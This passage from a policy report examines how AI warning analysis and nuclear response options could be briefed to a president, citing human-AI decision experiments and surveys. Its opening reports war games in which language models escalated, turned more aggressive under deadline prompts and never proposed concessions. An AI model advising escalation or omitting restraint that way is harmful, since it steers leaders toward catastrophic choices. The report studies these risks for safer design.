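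Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial." He also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change in GPT-5.2. No humans played the same games, so there is no way to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. All the games were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* raises the possibility that prompting in another language, with different cultural associations, would produce more restraint.

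These objections weaken the claim that language models are naturally warlike, but a practical problem remains. If a few lines in a prompt can turn a model's advice from restrained to aggressive, whoever writes the prompt has great influence over that advice. A staff officer in a real crisis might describe the adversary as reckless and the opportunity as brief without realizing how much the wording mattered. And an evaluation that used only calm scenarios would have made GPT-5.2 look safe.

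The deadline result may not fully apply to launch on warning. In Payne's games, a model that waited could lose everything when time ran out, whereas a president who waits still has the submarines. A prompt that mentioned the countdown but not the submarines would give the model a more desperate problem than the president's.

Payne also had the models act as leaders, so nobody had to decide whether to follow them. Computer Weekly notes that his study did not directly examine automation bias. The Israeli personnel's distrust of high-damage strikes suggests that a president might immediately reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. But a president might also accept one after months of good advice on smaller matters.

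Skepticism would protect the president less against the missing concessions. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by both making concessions, but a model that behaved as these three did might draft a list of options that included none. The president could reject every option on that list and still not think of offering a concession.

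## Presenting AI analysis when there are only minutes

Designers can make people less likely to follow bad machine advice, or to ignore good advice, by changing how the advice reaches them. Most of these changes take time, and an American president might have as little as half a minute to deliberate, so designers need to know how many seconds each change adds.

### Do people and AI do better together?

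People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, the average gain over people alone was 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the two.

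The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarizes the earlier review, combinations gained 0.46 when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, they scored 0.54 below the AI alone. Nobody knows which case applies to missile warnings, because there have been no real attacks on which to score the crews or the software.

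The newer analysis also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory and might reflect other features of those experiments. But dividing the work this way suits a warning center, because software can sort signals quickly and officers can look for evidence that the software never received.

The experiments in this section mostly used puzzles, medical images or everyday judgments. Participants typically worked alone, judged many cases in a row, and received advice that was right 70 or 75 percent of the time. A president would face a single case on a conference call, with millions of lives at stake. The experiments can suggest which way a design shifts people's judgments and roughly how long it takes, but not how strongly it would affect a president.

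### What the AI may contribute

Software could detect missiles, summarize reports, infer an adversary's intentions or recommend a response. Each of these uses is riskier than the one before, mainly because staff have fewer ways to check the output before the deadline.

| Contribution | Example | How staff could check it within minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "These four objects are ballistic missiles" | Compare it with another sensor |
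| Summary | "Satellites detected four missiles, and nobody announced a test" | Compare it with the original reports |
| Inference about intent | "The adversary is starting a war" | No direct check |
| Recommendation | "Launch the second option now" | No direct check, and the answer depends on values as well as facts |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports a similar ranking from a workshop of 30 specialists. They considered maintenance and early warning low-stakes uses, and planning, targeting and decision support riskier ones. They also worried about using AI to predict an adversary's behavior. They understood that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data. Early warning is low-risk only if officers can still see the separate sensor reports, because a warning error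 would affect everything the president hears.

Authors disagree about which uses of AI to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of the system, such as launch authority. Shanahan considered the language models of 2025 unfit for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, a view that would also rule out many AI summaries.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives an experimental reason for AI to present evidence without recommending a decision. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received recommendations needed less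 evidence before they said yes. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this. People who only explored the evidence needed about as much as those with no AI.

Two warning crews can be equally accurate but make very different mistakes. In a hundred simulated warnings, one crew might make ten errors by accepting false alarms, and the other might make ten by missing attacks. A crew that lowers its standard of evidence becomes more likely to accept false alarms. The recommendations in this experiment made participants somewhat less cautious, though they stayed cautious overall.

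People who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds, while those who simply received a recommendation took 28.9. The extra 20 seconds would take up about 4 percent of an eight-minute deliberation, but more than a fifth of a 90-second one. Some workshop participants feared that AI would shorten decisions by encouraging leaders to act sooner, and a recommendation seems the part of the AI's analysis most likely to do that.

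When there are only minutes to decide, software should do no more than detect and summarize. Any inferences it makes about an adversary's intentions should come in the days before, when analysts have time to question them.

### Who sees it first

The president could see the software's output directly or hear about it from officers who have checked it. None of these experiments compares the two, but several measure how well experts resist wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. When they saw only the AI's label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave incorrect suggestions.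 The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists, but it was still present.

Expert staff are therefore a better first audience than the president, but not a reliable filter if they only read the output. They need separate evidence and time to look at it, and they may also need to divide the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who use AI agents often have to pursue their own goal and supervise the software at the same time. A warning center could have one officer work with the software while another watches the sensors and challenges its output.

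This need not delay the president. In Blair's timeline, staff take about five minutes after the first assessment to find the president and connect advisers, and the crew could keep checking during that time. If a submarine attacked from nearby and the president answered immediately, the crew would have to finish within the first four minutes or use some of the president's time.

Staff can also lose information, for example by turning a software estimate of 67 percent into "medium confidence" before it reaches the president. The officer on the call should therefore say who checked the analysis and whether anyone disagreed, which takes about five seconds. The same rule should apply to the president's visual display, for which the Pentagon approved requirements in 2018. If the display showed a live AI score that no officer had released, the president would see the score before hearing any objection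 to it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who sees the AI's "attack, 0.92" before looking at the sensor reports will probably give a higher estimate than one who starts with the reports. One remedy is to have officers record their own judgment before they see the AI's estimate. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs."

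Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants saw its recommendation and a short reason immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, and could then change their answer. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a countdown of 60 seconds for each alien.

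| Condition | Accuracy score | Seconds per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, no AI | 51% | 44 | |
| Countdown, AI shown first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Countdown, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| No countdown, AI shown first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No countdown, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |

With the countdown, people who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer and followed poor advice 15 percentage points less often. Their accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because having their own answer also led them to ignore some good advice. Without the countdown, the two formats did not differ significantly.

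Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's answer first gives the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. That makes sense for a doctor with a queue of patients, whose mistakes are about equally harmful. In a nuclear warning, accepting one false report of an attack could be catastrophic, so it may be reasonable to take 14 seconds longer to follow bad advice less often. But waiting to show the AI's answer might also lead an officer to reject a correct finding that a warning is false.

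Among participants who saw a mixture of formats under time pressure, only those who generally relied too much on the AI benefited from answering before they saw its answer. They scored 70 percent on hard puzzles when they answered first, compared with 55 percent when the AI's answer came first. In the team's smaller experiment, people who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after it ended. Crews who train only for the fastest attack might likewise hurry in a crisis that gives them hours.

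Experts also lean on AI more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's help. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate because of its wrong advice. Time pressure made such errors larger but no more frequent. However, Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

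Forcing people to think can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The strictest methods tend to work best, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that users often find them frustrating, and a crew in a hurry might skip a step it dislikes.

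Everyone in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues answered before receiving any advice. This may partly explain the West Point cadets' low rate of switching answers, and officers who see the software's answer first might follow it more often.

Recording a judgment first doesn't protect people from false reassurance when the AI's answer matches theirs. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis and then heard a spoken AI recommendation. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their final decision when the recommendation matched their choice, and 6.0 seconds when it didn't. A crew whose estimate matches the software's might stop looking for contrary evidence just as quickly, so its members should write down the best reason to doubt their estimate along with the estimate itself.

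Two officers could each give a judgment while the software processes the same data, so this might not take any of the president's time. Asking the president to state a view first would be a mistake, because advisers might then tailor what they say to it. The president can instead hear the officers' judgments before the software's analysis.

### Reasons, sources and the age of the data

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people lowered their standard of evidence most when the AI added an explanation to its recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an exploratory result that people were best at telling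 right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed them down.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people rejected wrong advice about as often as before (37.7 percent with explanations and 40.0 percent without). Their decisions improved because they followed a mostly reliable adviser more often, and there was no sign that they had become better at noticing its mistakes.

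A warning briefing should give only reasons that staff can check quickly. An officer can compare "two satellites detected four plumes" with the sensor reports in seconds, but can't do that with "the pattern is consistent with a first strike," even though it sounds more expert. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They add that an AI's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

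None of these experiments tested whether stating the source and age of the data helps, but the way the sensors work is a reason to do it. The satellites' plume data end when the missiles' engines burn out. At minute nine, when the president's briefing begins on Blair's timeline, the newest plume data would be two to five minutes old, and radar might not yet have detected anything. Software could still show the missiles moving smoothly along their predicted paths, and the president might think the sensors were following them live. An officer speaking at 150 words a minute can give the source and age of the data in about five seconds.

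### Showing disagreement

If software combines every source into one conclusion, the president cannot tell whether the sources agreed. Showing each source's result could solve this, and Mishra and colleagues tested the idea with the used cars. The AI judged each price from photographs, from the car's specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined judgment, and others saw all three. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its judgments from the photographs and the specifications agreed.

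Participants still treated agreement between the sources as proof that the advice was right. Those who saw all three verdicts followed correct advice more often than those who did not (74.7 percent of the time versus 69.8 percent), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35.8 percent versus 41.9 percent). Seeing the verdicts changed people's decisions only when the sources agreed.

Whether such a persuasive display helps depends on how often the advice is right. When the advice was right 75 percent of the time, people's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to less reliable advice, the display would reduce accuracy once the advice was right less than about 55 percent of the time. It would therefore do the most harm with the kind of warning that is usually false. In the invented peacetime example, where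 only 3.5 percent of satellite warnings are real, accuracy would fall by nearly six points.

Agreement between real sensors, unlike agreement in this experiment, can be strong evidence, but only if the sensors' errors are independent, so the president needs to hear whether they are. Saying "Satellites and radar agree, and they use separate software" takes about four seconds.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate results only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for reliability, and explaining its cause. They have not tested these ideas. Showing results only when they conflict would suit several AI models that work from the same data, since their agreement is weak evidence. It would be wrong for satellites and radar, because the president needs to know when they agree.

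Too many opinions can also confuse people. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 participants received advice from one, three or five AIs on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Small panels improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI made it easier to resist the majority, while wide disagreement left people confused.

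This suggests that a short briefing should present the main assessment and the strongest objection to it, with a reason, in about ten seconds. Telling the president that "four of five models agree" would create pressure to conform without explaining why the fifth disagrees. The experiment used AI advisers, so it cannot show how a president would react to a dissenting officer.

### When the situation is unlike the tests

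Software may encounter a new missile, an unfamiliar kind of jamming or a combination of faults that nobody included in its tests. Having a person work with it may not help much in these cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study of three difficult tasks in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. To improve on the software's analysis, the crew would need evidence that the software lacks.

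When the AI can't give a reliable assessment, the display should read "no assessment" and show the sensor reports. A blank screen could be mistaken for a sign that no attack is under way. A score with a disclaimer would be little better, since Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that even an arbitrary number can influence people's judgments if they see it first.

Because software may not recognize that a case is unfamiliar, engineers should list in advance the missile types, sensors and conditions they have tested. If the case is not on the list, or the software has changed since the tests, the duty officer should leave the software's assessment out of the call and tell the president so, which takes about six seconds.

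Withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people personal finance advice from an AI that either always answered or sometimes declined. Self-described experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes declined, while others tended to accept less. That AI declined at random, and its advice was no better than the other AI's. Experienced officers might similarly trust warning software more because it sometimes withholds an assessment, even if it does not withhold one in the cases where doing so matters.

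### A 60-second briefing

The briefing below is an invented example for a president who joins the call nine minutes into a possible attack by missiles that would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Its 146 words take just under a minute to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

| Part | What the officer says | Seconds | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "Eight minutes ago, satellites detected four missiles rising from a foreign test range. Their engines have burned out, so our newest data are three minutes old." | 10 | Nothing on source or data age in these experiments |
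| Inference | "Our watch officers checked the satellite data themselves and think this is probably a test." | 6 | Judging before seeing AI advice, on logic puzzles (Swaroop and colleagues) |
| Confidence | "Allowing for the current crisis, they think an attack is unlikely, about 25 percent." | 6 | A word with a percentage, on readers (Mandel and Irwin) |
| Strongest contrary evidence | "The strongest evidence against them is that nobody announced a test and one missile may be heading toward us. One senior analyst thinks it is an attack." | 11 | A single dissent among AI advisers (Tsuchiya and Baba) |
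| Limits of the software | "Nobody has tested our software on this missile, so we are not using it." | 6 | Withholding advice at random, in personal finance (Wolczynski and colleagues) |
| What will be known in five minutes | "Within five minutes, radar should show whether any missile is coming here." | 5 | Nothing in these experiments |
| What waiting costs | "If you wait for that, you will still have about two minutes to decide whether to fire our land-based missiles before impact. If you wait longer, we could lose some of them, but our submarines could still retaliate." | 15 | Nothing in these experiments |

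These experiments tested only individual parts of this briefing, and none of the participants were national leaders. The parts about radar and waiting may matter most to a president deciding whether to hold back, but they have no direct experimental support. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop widely agreed that more psychological research is needed on how people react to different ways of presenting information, with or without AI.

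The sentence about the senior analyst is the hardest to judge. It might stop the president from dismissing the warning too easily, but "it is an attack" is the most frightening phrase in the briefing and could influence the president more than the 25 percent estimate. Exercises could compare versions of the briefing with and without the sentence.

The briefing contains no recommendation, and a different officer should present the response options afterward. In an attack from a nearby submarine, even a one-minute briefing might be too long. An officer could then give only the first observation, the estimate and what would be lost by waiting. This would take about 26 seconds and might leave the president time for a question.

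## Presenting the choice of responses

After the warning briefing, the president receives a second one on the possible responses. Staff wrote most of these options long before the crisis, and how staff present the options can affect which one the president chooses.

### How a strike becomes an option

Planning starts with guidance from the president, which Kehler summarized for Knight-Boyle as "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The defense secretary turns it into more detailed guidance, including priorities among the plans, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns that into instructions for the military commands. Planners pick the targets and match each one with a weapon, considering the weapon's power, range and accuracy and the target's size and vulnerability. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict throughout the process. After the chairman,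 the defense secretary and their teams approve the options, the president receives a briefing on them.

Strategic Command keeps the plans up to date. If Russia dismantled some of its missile silos, for example, planners would remove them from the target list.

The finished options go into the "black book," the briefing book in the football. The book was once a heavy set of war plans, but after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense and complicated for a quick decision, the government replaced it with a simpler list. One of Bill Clinton's military aides compared the list to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain.

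Carter had a point, since nobody can read a war plan in eight minutes. But a short list has to leave out most of the judgments behind it, such as which targets planners rejected or how they estimated the deaths. It can also hide whose goals the options serve. A new president may keep a predecessor's guidance, and would then be choosing among strikes designed for the predecessor's aims.

A president may also overlook an option that is missing from the list. Waiting is always possible, but advisers might not say so, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Outsiders cannot check whether the black book lists waiting as an option, because the book is secret.

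### Options written during a crisis

If no prepared option fits, Strategic Command may have time to write a small new one, a process it calls adaptive planning. That time includes a review by lawyers and planners at Strategic Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff before the president sees the new option.

When Kehler led the command, he sometimes gave his staff exercises on situations that the planning guidance did not cover. He was thinking of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which he called a "failure of imagination." He wanted planners to practice reacting to a surprise, though he did not expect them to predict the next one.

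Cotton hoped software would cut the time needed for a new option from hours to minutes. Suppose drafting an option takes 90 minutes and reviewing it takes 30. If software drafted it in two minutes, the president would still wait 32 minutes. To deliver it in a couple of minutes, the command would have to skip the review or have software do it too.

Skipping the review would be a mistake, because that is when people who did not write the option can find its flaws. The reviewers also need estimates of civilian deaths from a source other than the software that drafted the strike.

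If options take little work to draft, staff might also offer ten strikes of different sizes instead of three, some of which would arrive after the president had begun to decide. *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making* (Mintz, Geva and colleagues, 2014) suggests that leaders decide in two stages, beginning by screening the options. If so, a president who has already ruled out waiting might compare a new strike only with the other strikes. The briefer should therefore repeat the whole list of options, including waiting, whenever someone adds to it.

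Software might be more useful for finding alternatives to a strike. For each strike it drafts, staff could require it to propose at least one non-nuclear way to achieve the same goal. They would have to ask for this explicitly, because the language models in Payne's war games never chose a concession.

### Support for a smaller bomb

In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey that later studies of nuclear choices build on. Participants imagined a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on civilians would save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American, about 56 percent would approve the strike if it killed 100,000 Iranians, and approval fell only to about 48 percent if it killed two million. In both cases about 59 percent would support a president who decided to strike.

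*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenario with 2,957 American adults in the fall of 2024. The sample had about as many men as women, and as many Republicans as Democrats. Participants chose between a nuclear strike on an Iranian city and continuing a ground war that the United States expected to win. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and half that it would kill two million. The number of American troops who would die in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000. One version described only political tension and public opposition to the war, and did not mention troop deaths.

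When the text did not mention troop deaths, about 14 percent chose the smaller strike and 15 percent the larger one. More than 20 percent chose a strike to save 100 troops. With 40,000 troops at risk, support rose to 50 percent for the smaller strike and 36 percent for the larger. These figures are lower than in 2017, but the samples differed, so the difference is not evidence that Americans have become more cautious.

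Later in the survey, everyone chose again from a list with both strikes and the ground war.

| Strike participants saw first | Chose a strike the first time | Chose a strike from the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% smaller, 4.0% larger) |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% smaller, 5.1% larger) |

In the second group, support for using a nuclear weapon rose by more than 12 points once a smaller strike was available. One participant who chose the smaller strike wrote that "it's kind of like a bargain." Part of this rise may be reasonable, because someone willing to kill 100,000 people, but not two million, to save the troops had no way to say so the first time.

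That can't explain the difference between the groups in the last column. Both groups had the same three options, but 40 percent of those who had started with the larger strike chose a nuclear weapon, compared with 32 percent of the others. With more than a thousand people in each group, the gap is too large to be chance. The smaller strike probably seemed more moderate to people who had first considered killing two million. An officer who briefs a president on the largest strike first might create the same impression without meaning to.

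The published study found little overall sign of a decoy effect, in which adding a worse option makes an existing one more attractive, though Scientific American had described the result that way before publication. Adding the larger strike reduced support for the smaller one from 31.6 to 28.2 percent, as some people switched to the larger strike and others gave up on bombing. Across both groups, 59 people abandoned a strike for the ground war when they saw the two options side by side.

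The survey is only a rough guide to how a president would behave under attack. Participants decided, with no deadline, whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war they expected to win. They could always choose the ground war instead, so the study cannot show what happens when every option is a nuclear strike.

### Leaving out "do not launch"

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested that question with Slovic, Post and others. Some participants chose among strikes with different death tolls, while others could also choose not to launch. More people decided against a launch when they were offered that option. Weiner told Scientific American that the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. She concludes that such people had wanted to refuse but had not thought to ask for an option they had not been offered.

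Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that the effect is large, and that most people choose some form of retaliation when the list doesn't include a "no launch" option. But neither account gives percentages, and *Charting a Path* lists the experiment as a manuscript.

Weiner's interpretation also depends on whether participants could reject every option, as a real president can. Neither account mentions this. If participants had to choose one of the strikes, they may have picked the smallest only because they couldn't decline, and the result would be weak evidence about what they forgot. The experiment would be more convincing if participants could speak or write their own answer and the researchers counted how many asked to wait.

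### Playing the president

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, had already built a simulation that comes closer to the real situation. In the Nuclear Biscuit, a participant wearing a virtual reality headset plays the president and learns that missiles are on the way. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a clock that counts down from 15 minutes while a voice from Strategic Command presses for a decision. When the journalist Julian Borger took part, people shouted at him through his earpiece and from screens, and three sheets of paper on his desk listed strikes that would kill between five million and 45 million people (Borger, 2021, *'15 minutes to save the world'*).

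Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They collected the data between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

Most participants chose to launch, but accounts differ on how many. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, puts the share at two-thirds and adds that many escalated the conflict even after warnings that the alarm might be false. Press reports gave a figure of 90 percent of 79 participants. The two figures may refer to different parts of the project, and neither is broken down by condition.

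The best source for settling this is the set of transcripts that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited for *Nuclear Biscuit*, which cover what participants did and the interviews held afterward. Their release was set for December 2025. The transcripts could show how many participants launched, what information they asked for, and whether anyone asked to wait.

Even the lower figure would be alarming, but the list of options may partly explain it. In Borger's session, the option on the mildest sheet would still have killed five million people. If the experiments used the same sheets, participants who wanted to wait had to think of that themselves, so we cannot tell from the simulation how many would have launched if a fourth sheet had offered "wait."

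The participants also had no presidential experience and knew that nobody would die. Global Zero, the campaign group that Blair co-founded, helped fund and design the project. Its involvement does not invalidate the results, but it makes the transcripts more valuable, because people with other views can check them.

### The easiest goal to defend

In the interview, Weiner said that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and habits, and put protecting military assets ahead of human survival. This resembles the prominence effect, in which the goal that is easiest to justify crowds out the others. Slovic (2023) explains that people have to defend what they do more than what they say they value, so someone may sincerely say that foreign lives matter and then choose an option that gives those lives no weight. Slovic argues that national security is the easiest goal for governments to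 defend, and that humanitarian values can collapse when they conflict with it.

A president could more easily justify launching the silo-based missiles to save them than waiting and losing them. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the prominence effect and overconfidence among four biases that could affect decisions about nuclear deterrence. Time pressure may strengthen the prominence effect. Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. A president with only a few minutes to decide would rely mostly on such reactions.

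Protecting the missiles is not necessarily a bias, because a president might reason that they will deter a second attack and so save lives. The list should make that reasoning visible by giving the same types of consequences for every option, in the same order, including deaths at home and abroad, forces lost, and what the president could still do afterward. If it gave only the military result of each strike, the president would have to remember to consider lives without being prompted.

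The list can also imply a default, which is what happens if the president does not choose. Even if nothing is launched without the president's order, a countdown and a staff prepared only for a strike can make launching feel like the normal course and waiting feel like a failure to act.

### Presenting the deaths

People find it hard to judge a very large number of deaths by itself. In the 2024 survey, the two strikes had about equal support until at least 8,000 American troops were at risk, although one would have killed twenty times as many people as the other. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" for this loss of feeling as numbers grow. Seeing both numbers together makes the difference obvious, but it also made the smaller strike seem merciful. A list of responses could reduce that effect by putting waiting first, so that the president compares 100,000 deaths with none before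 comparing them with two million.

Some participants looked for a fair ratio, accepting 100,000 Iranian deaths for 40,000 American troops but rejecting two million. In written comments, several called the smaller strike the "most balanced" option. People wrote these comments after choosing, so the comments may not reveal what caused the choice. *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) found that the kind of thinking people described was related to the option they had just picked.

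Describing what a nuclear bomb does to people can lower support for using it. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarizes two survey experiments in which vivid information about these effects reduced support, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. Such descriptions would fit better in training than in a one-minute briefing, where advisers could use a graphic account of one option to push the president towards another.

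In the survey, the nuclear strike saved the troops, but after a missile warning, launching in retaliation would not stop the missiles already in flight. If the attack is real, the people they are aimed at are in the same danger whether the president launches or waits. A list that showed American deaths only beside "wait" would make it look as if launching could save them. Launching might prevent later attacks by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired, but staff should present that as a separate estimate.

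Staff should also avoid combining the possible outcomes into one figure for "expected deaths," which is calculated by multiplying the deaths in each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the chance of a false alarm is 75 percent, and a launch on a false alarm would provoke retaliation that killed 10 million Americans. Expected deaths from that mistake would be 7.5 million. But the real number would be either zero or 10 million, and the president could not see from the average that the deaths would come from launching too soon.

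### A list that includes waiting

The list below continues the invented example of four missiles from a foreign test range, with a 25 percent chance of an attack and a radar result due within five minutes. Its figures are also invented.

| Option | If this is an attack | If this is a test or a fault | What you could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for radar | We lose no missiles before the radar result | Nobody dies | Choose anything on this list, with about two minutes left to fire silo-based missiles |
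| Wait until after impact | We could lose a few of our several hundred silo-based missiles, and communications might suffer | Nobody dies | Retaliate with submarines and surviving missiles |
| Respond without nuclear weapons: call the other leader and get bombers into the air | More bombers survive; we could still lose some silo-based missiles | Nobody dies, but the other side may raise its alert | Choose anything on this list while time allows |
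| Small nuclear strike | 100,000 people die abroad, and the enemy may fire more missiles | 100,000 people die abroad, and we may have started a nuclear war | Launch more weapons, but not recall these |
| Large nuclear strike | 20 million people die abroad, and the enemy probably fires much of what it has left | 20 million people die abroad, and we have started a nuclear war | Very little |

The two middle columns matter most, because the president does not know which one describes the real situation. They show that each strike would kill the same number of people abroad whether or not anyone had attacked.

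An officer could introduce the list by saying: "You have five choices, and we are ready to carry out any of them. You can wait for radar, wait until after impact, respond without nuclear weapons, or order a small or a large nuclear strike. If this is an attack, none of these choices will stop the missiles already in flight." Saying this takes about 21 seconds, and the president could then ask about one or two options. If there is time to mention only two choices, waiting should be one of them.

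Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente also want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. Weiner asks for "equal visual and audio support." Staff need a plan for waiting that covers who checks the warning, when the president hears the result, and how the government would keep in touch with the submarines.

### Would this weaken deterrence?

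An enemy who learned that waiting was at the top of the American list might think a quick launch less likely. Anyone who argues that listing "do not launch" would prevent some launches cannot consistently dismiss this concern, because an enemy could take that effect into account.

But the launches the list prevents would mostly be ones the president did not want. The president can already choose to wait, and enemy planners already have to allow for that. A president who wants to retaliate can still pick a strike from the same page, and the submarines can retaliate after an attack in any case. The list would weaken deterrence only to the extent that deterrence depends on a president forgetting that waiting is an option, and a country should not rely on that.

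Including waiting in the list steers the president, as critics could also point out, but so does leaving it out. In the 2024 survey, even which strike people had seen earlier affected what they chose from an identical list, so no arrangement is likely to be completely neutral. Weiner's claim that there is "no harm in offering that option" is too simple, because a president who waits could lose missiles or contact with the forces. A list that left out those risks would be as misleading as one that left out waiting.

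The president could limit the steering by approving the order and wording of the list before any crisis, with advice from people who disagree about launch on warning. Staff should record every option they or their software removed from the list, and tell the president if an adviser objected to leaving one out. During the briefing, the president could also ask what other options exist that are not on the list.

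## Preparing the people who decide

A president who first sees the list of options during an attack has to learn to read it while choosing from it. Launch crews and command staff practice their parts regularly, but presidents mostly receive briefings, and only a few are publicly known to have rehearsed the decision itself.

### Who practices and who faces screening

American launch officers have to qualify for the job, and they keep training in simulators afterward. They also come under the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the Pentagon checks the health, conduct, and drug and alcohol use of people with nuclear duties. Supervisors can take someone off duty even for a new prescription that causes drowsiness.

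Headquarters staff practice on a larger scale in Global Thunder, an exercise that Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) holds every year. According to Breaking Defense (2017), one of these exercises lasted ten days, and a clock in the command post counted down to when the simulated attack would destroy the headquarters. Brig. Gen. Gregory Bowen commanded the exercise when Gen. John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, had to sleep. A president, by contrast, keeps sole authority all night unless he or she formally hands over the powers of the office.

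Even the professionals may get less practice at nuclear war than these exercises suggest. According to Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, many exercises either avoid a nuclear exchange or effectively end once one starts. Staff who train this way would have little experience of the hours after an attack, when a president who had chosen to wait would need them most.

Nobody screens a president for nuclear duty. Blair thought that a president could get a launch order carried out in any state of mind. Requiring a medical certificate would give doctors or officers a veto over the voters' choice. The legal checks on an unfit president also have problems. Preparing leaders for the decision leaves the choice of leader to the voters, but it works only if the leader cooperates.

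### What presidents already know

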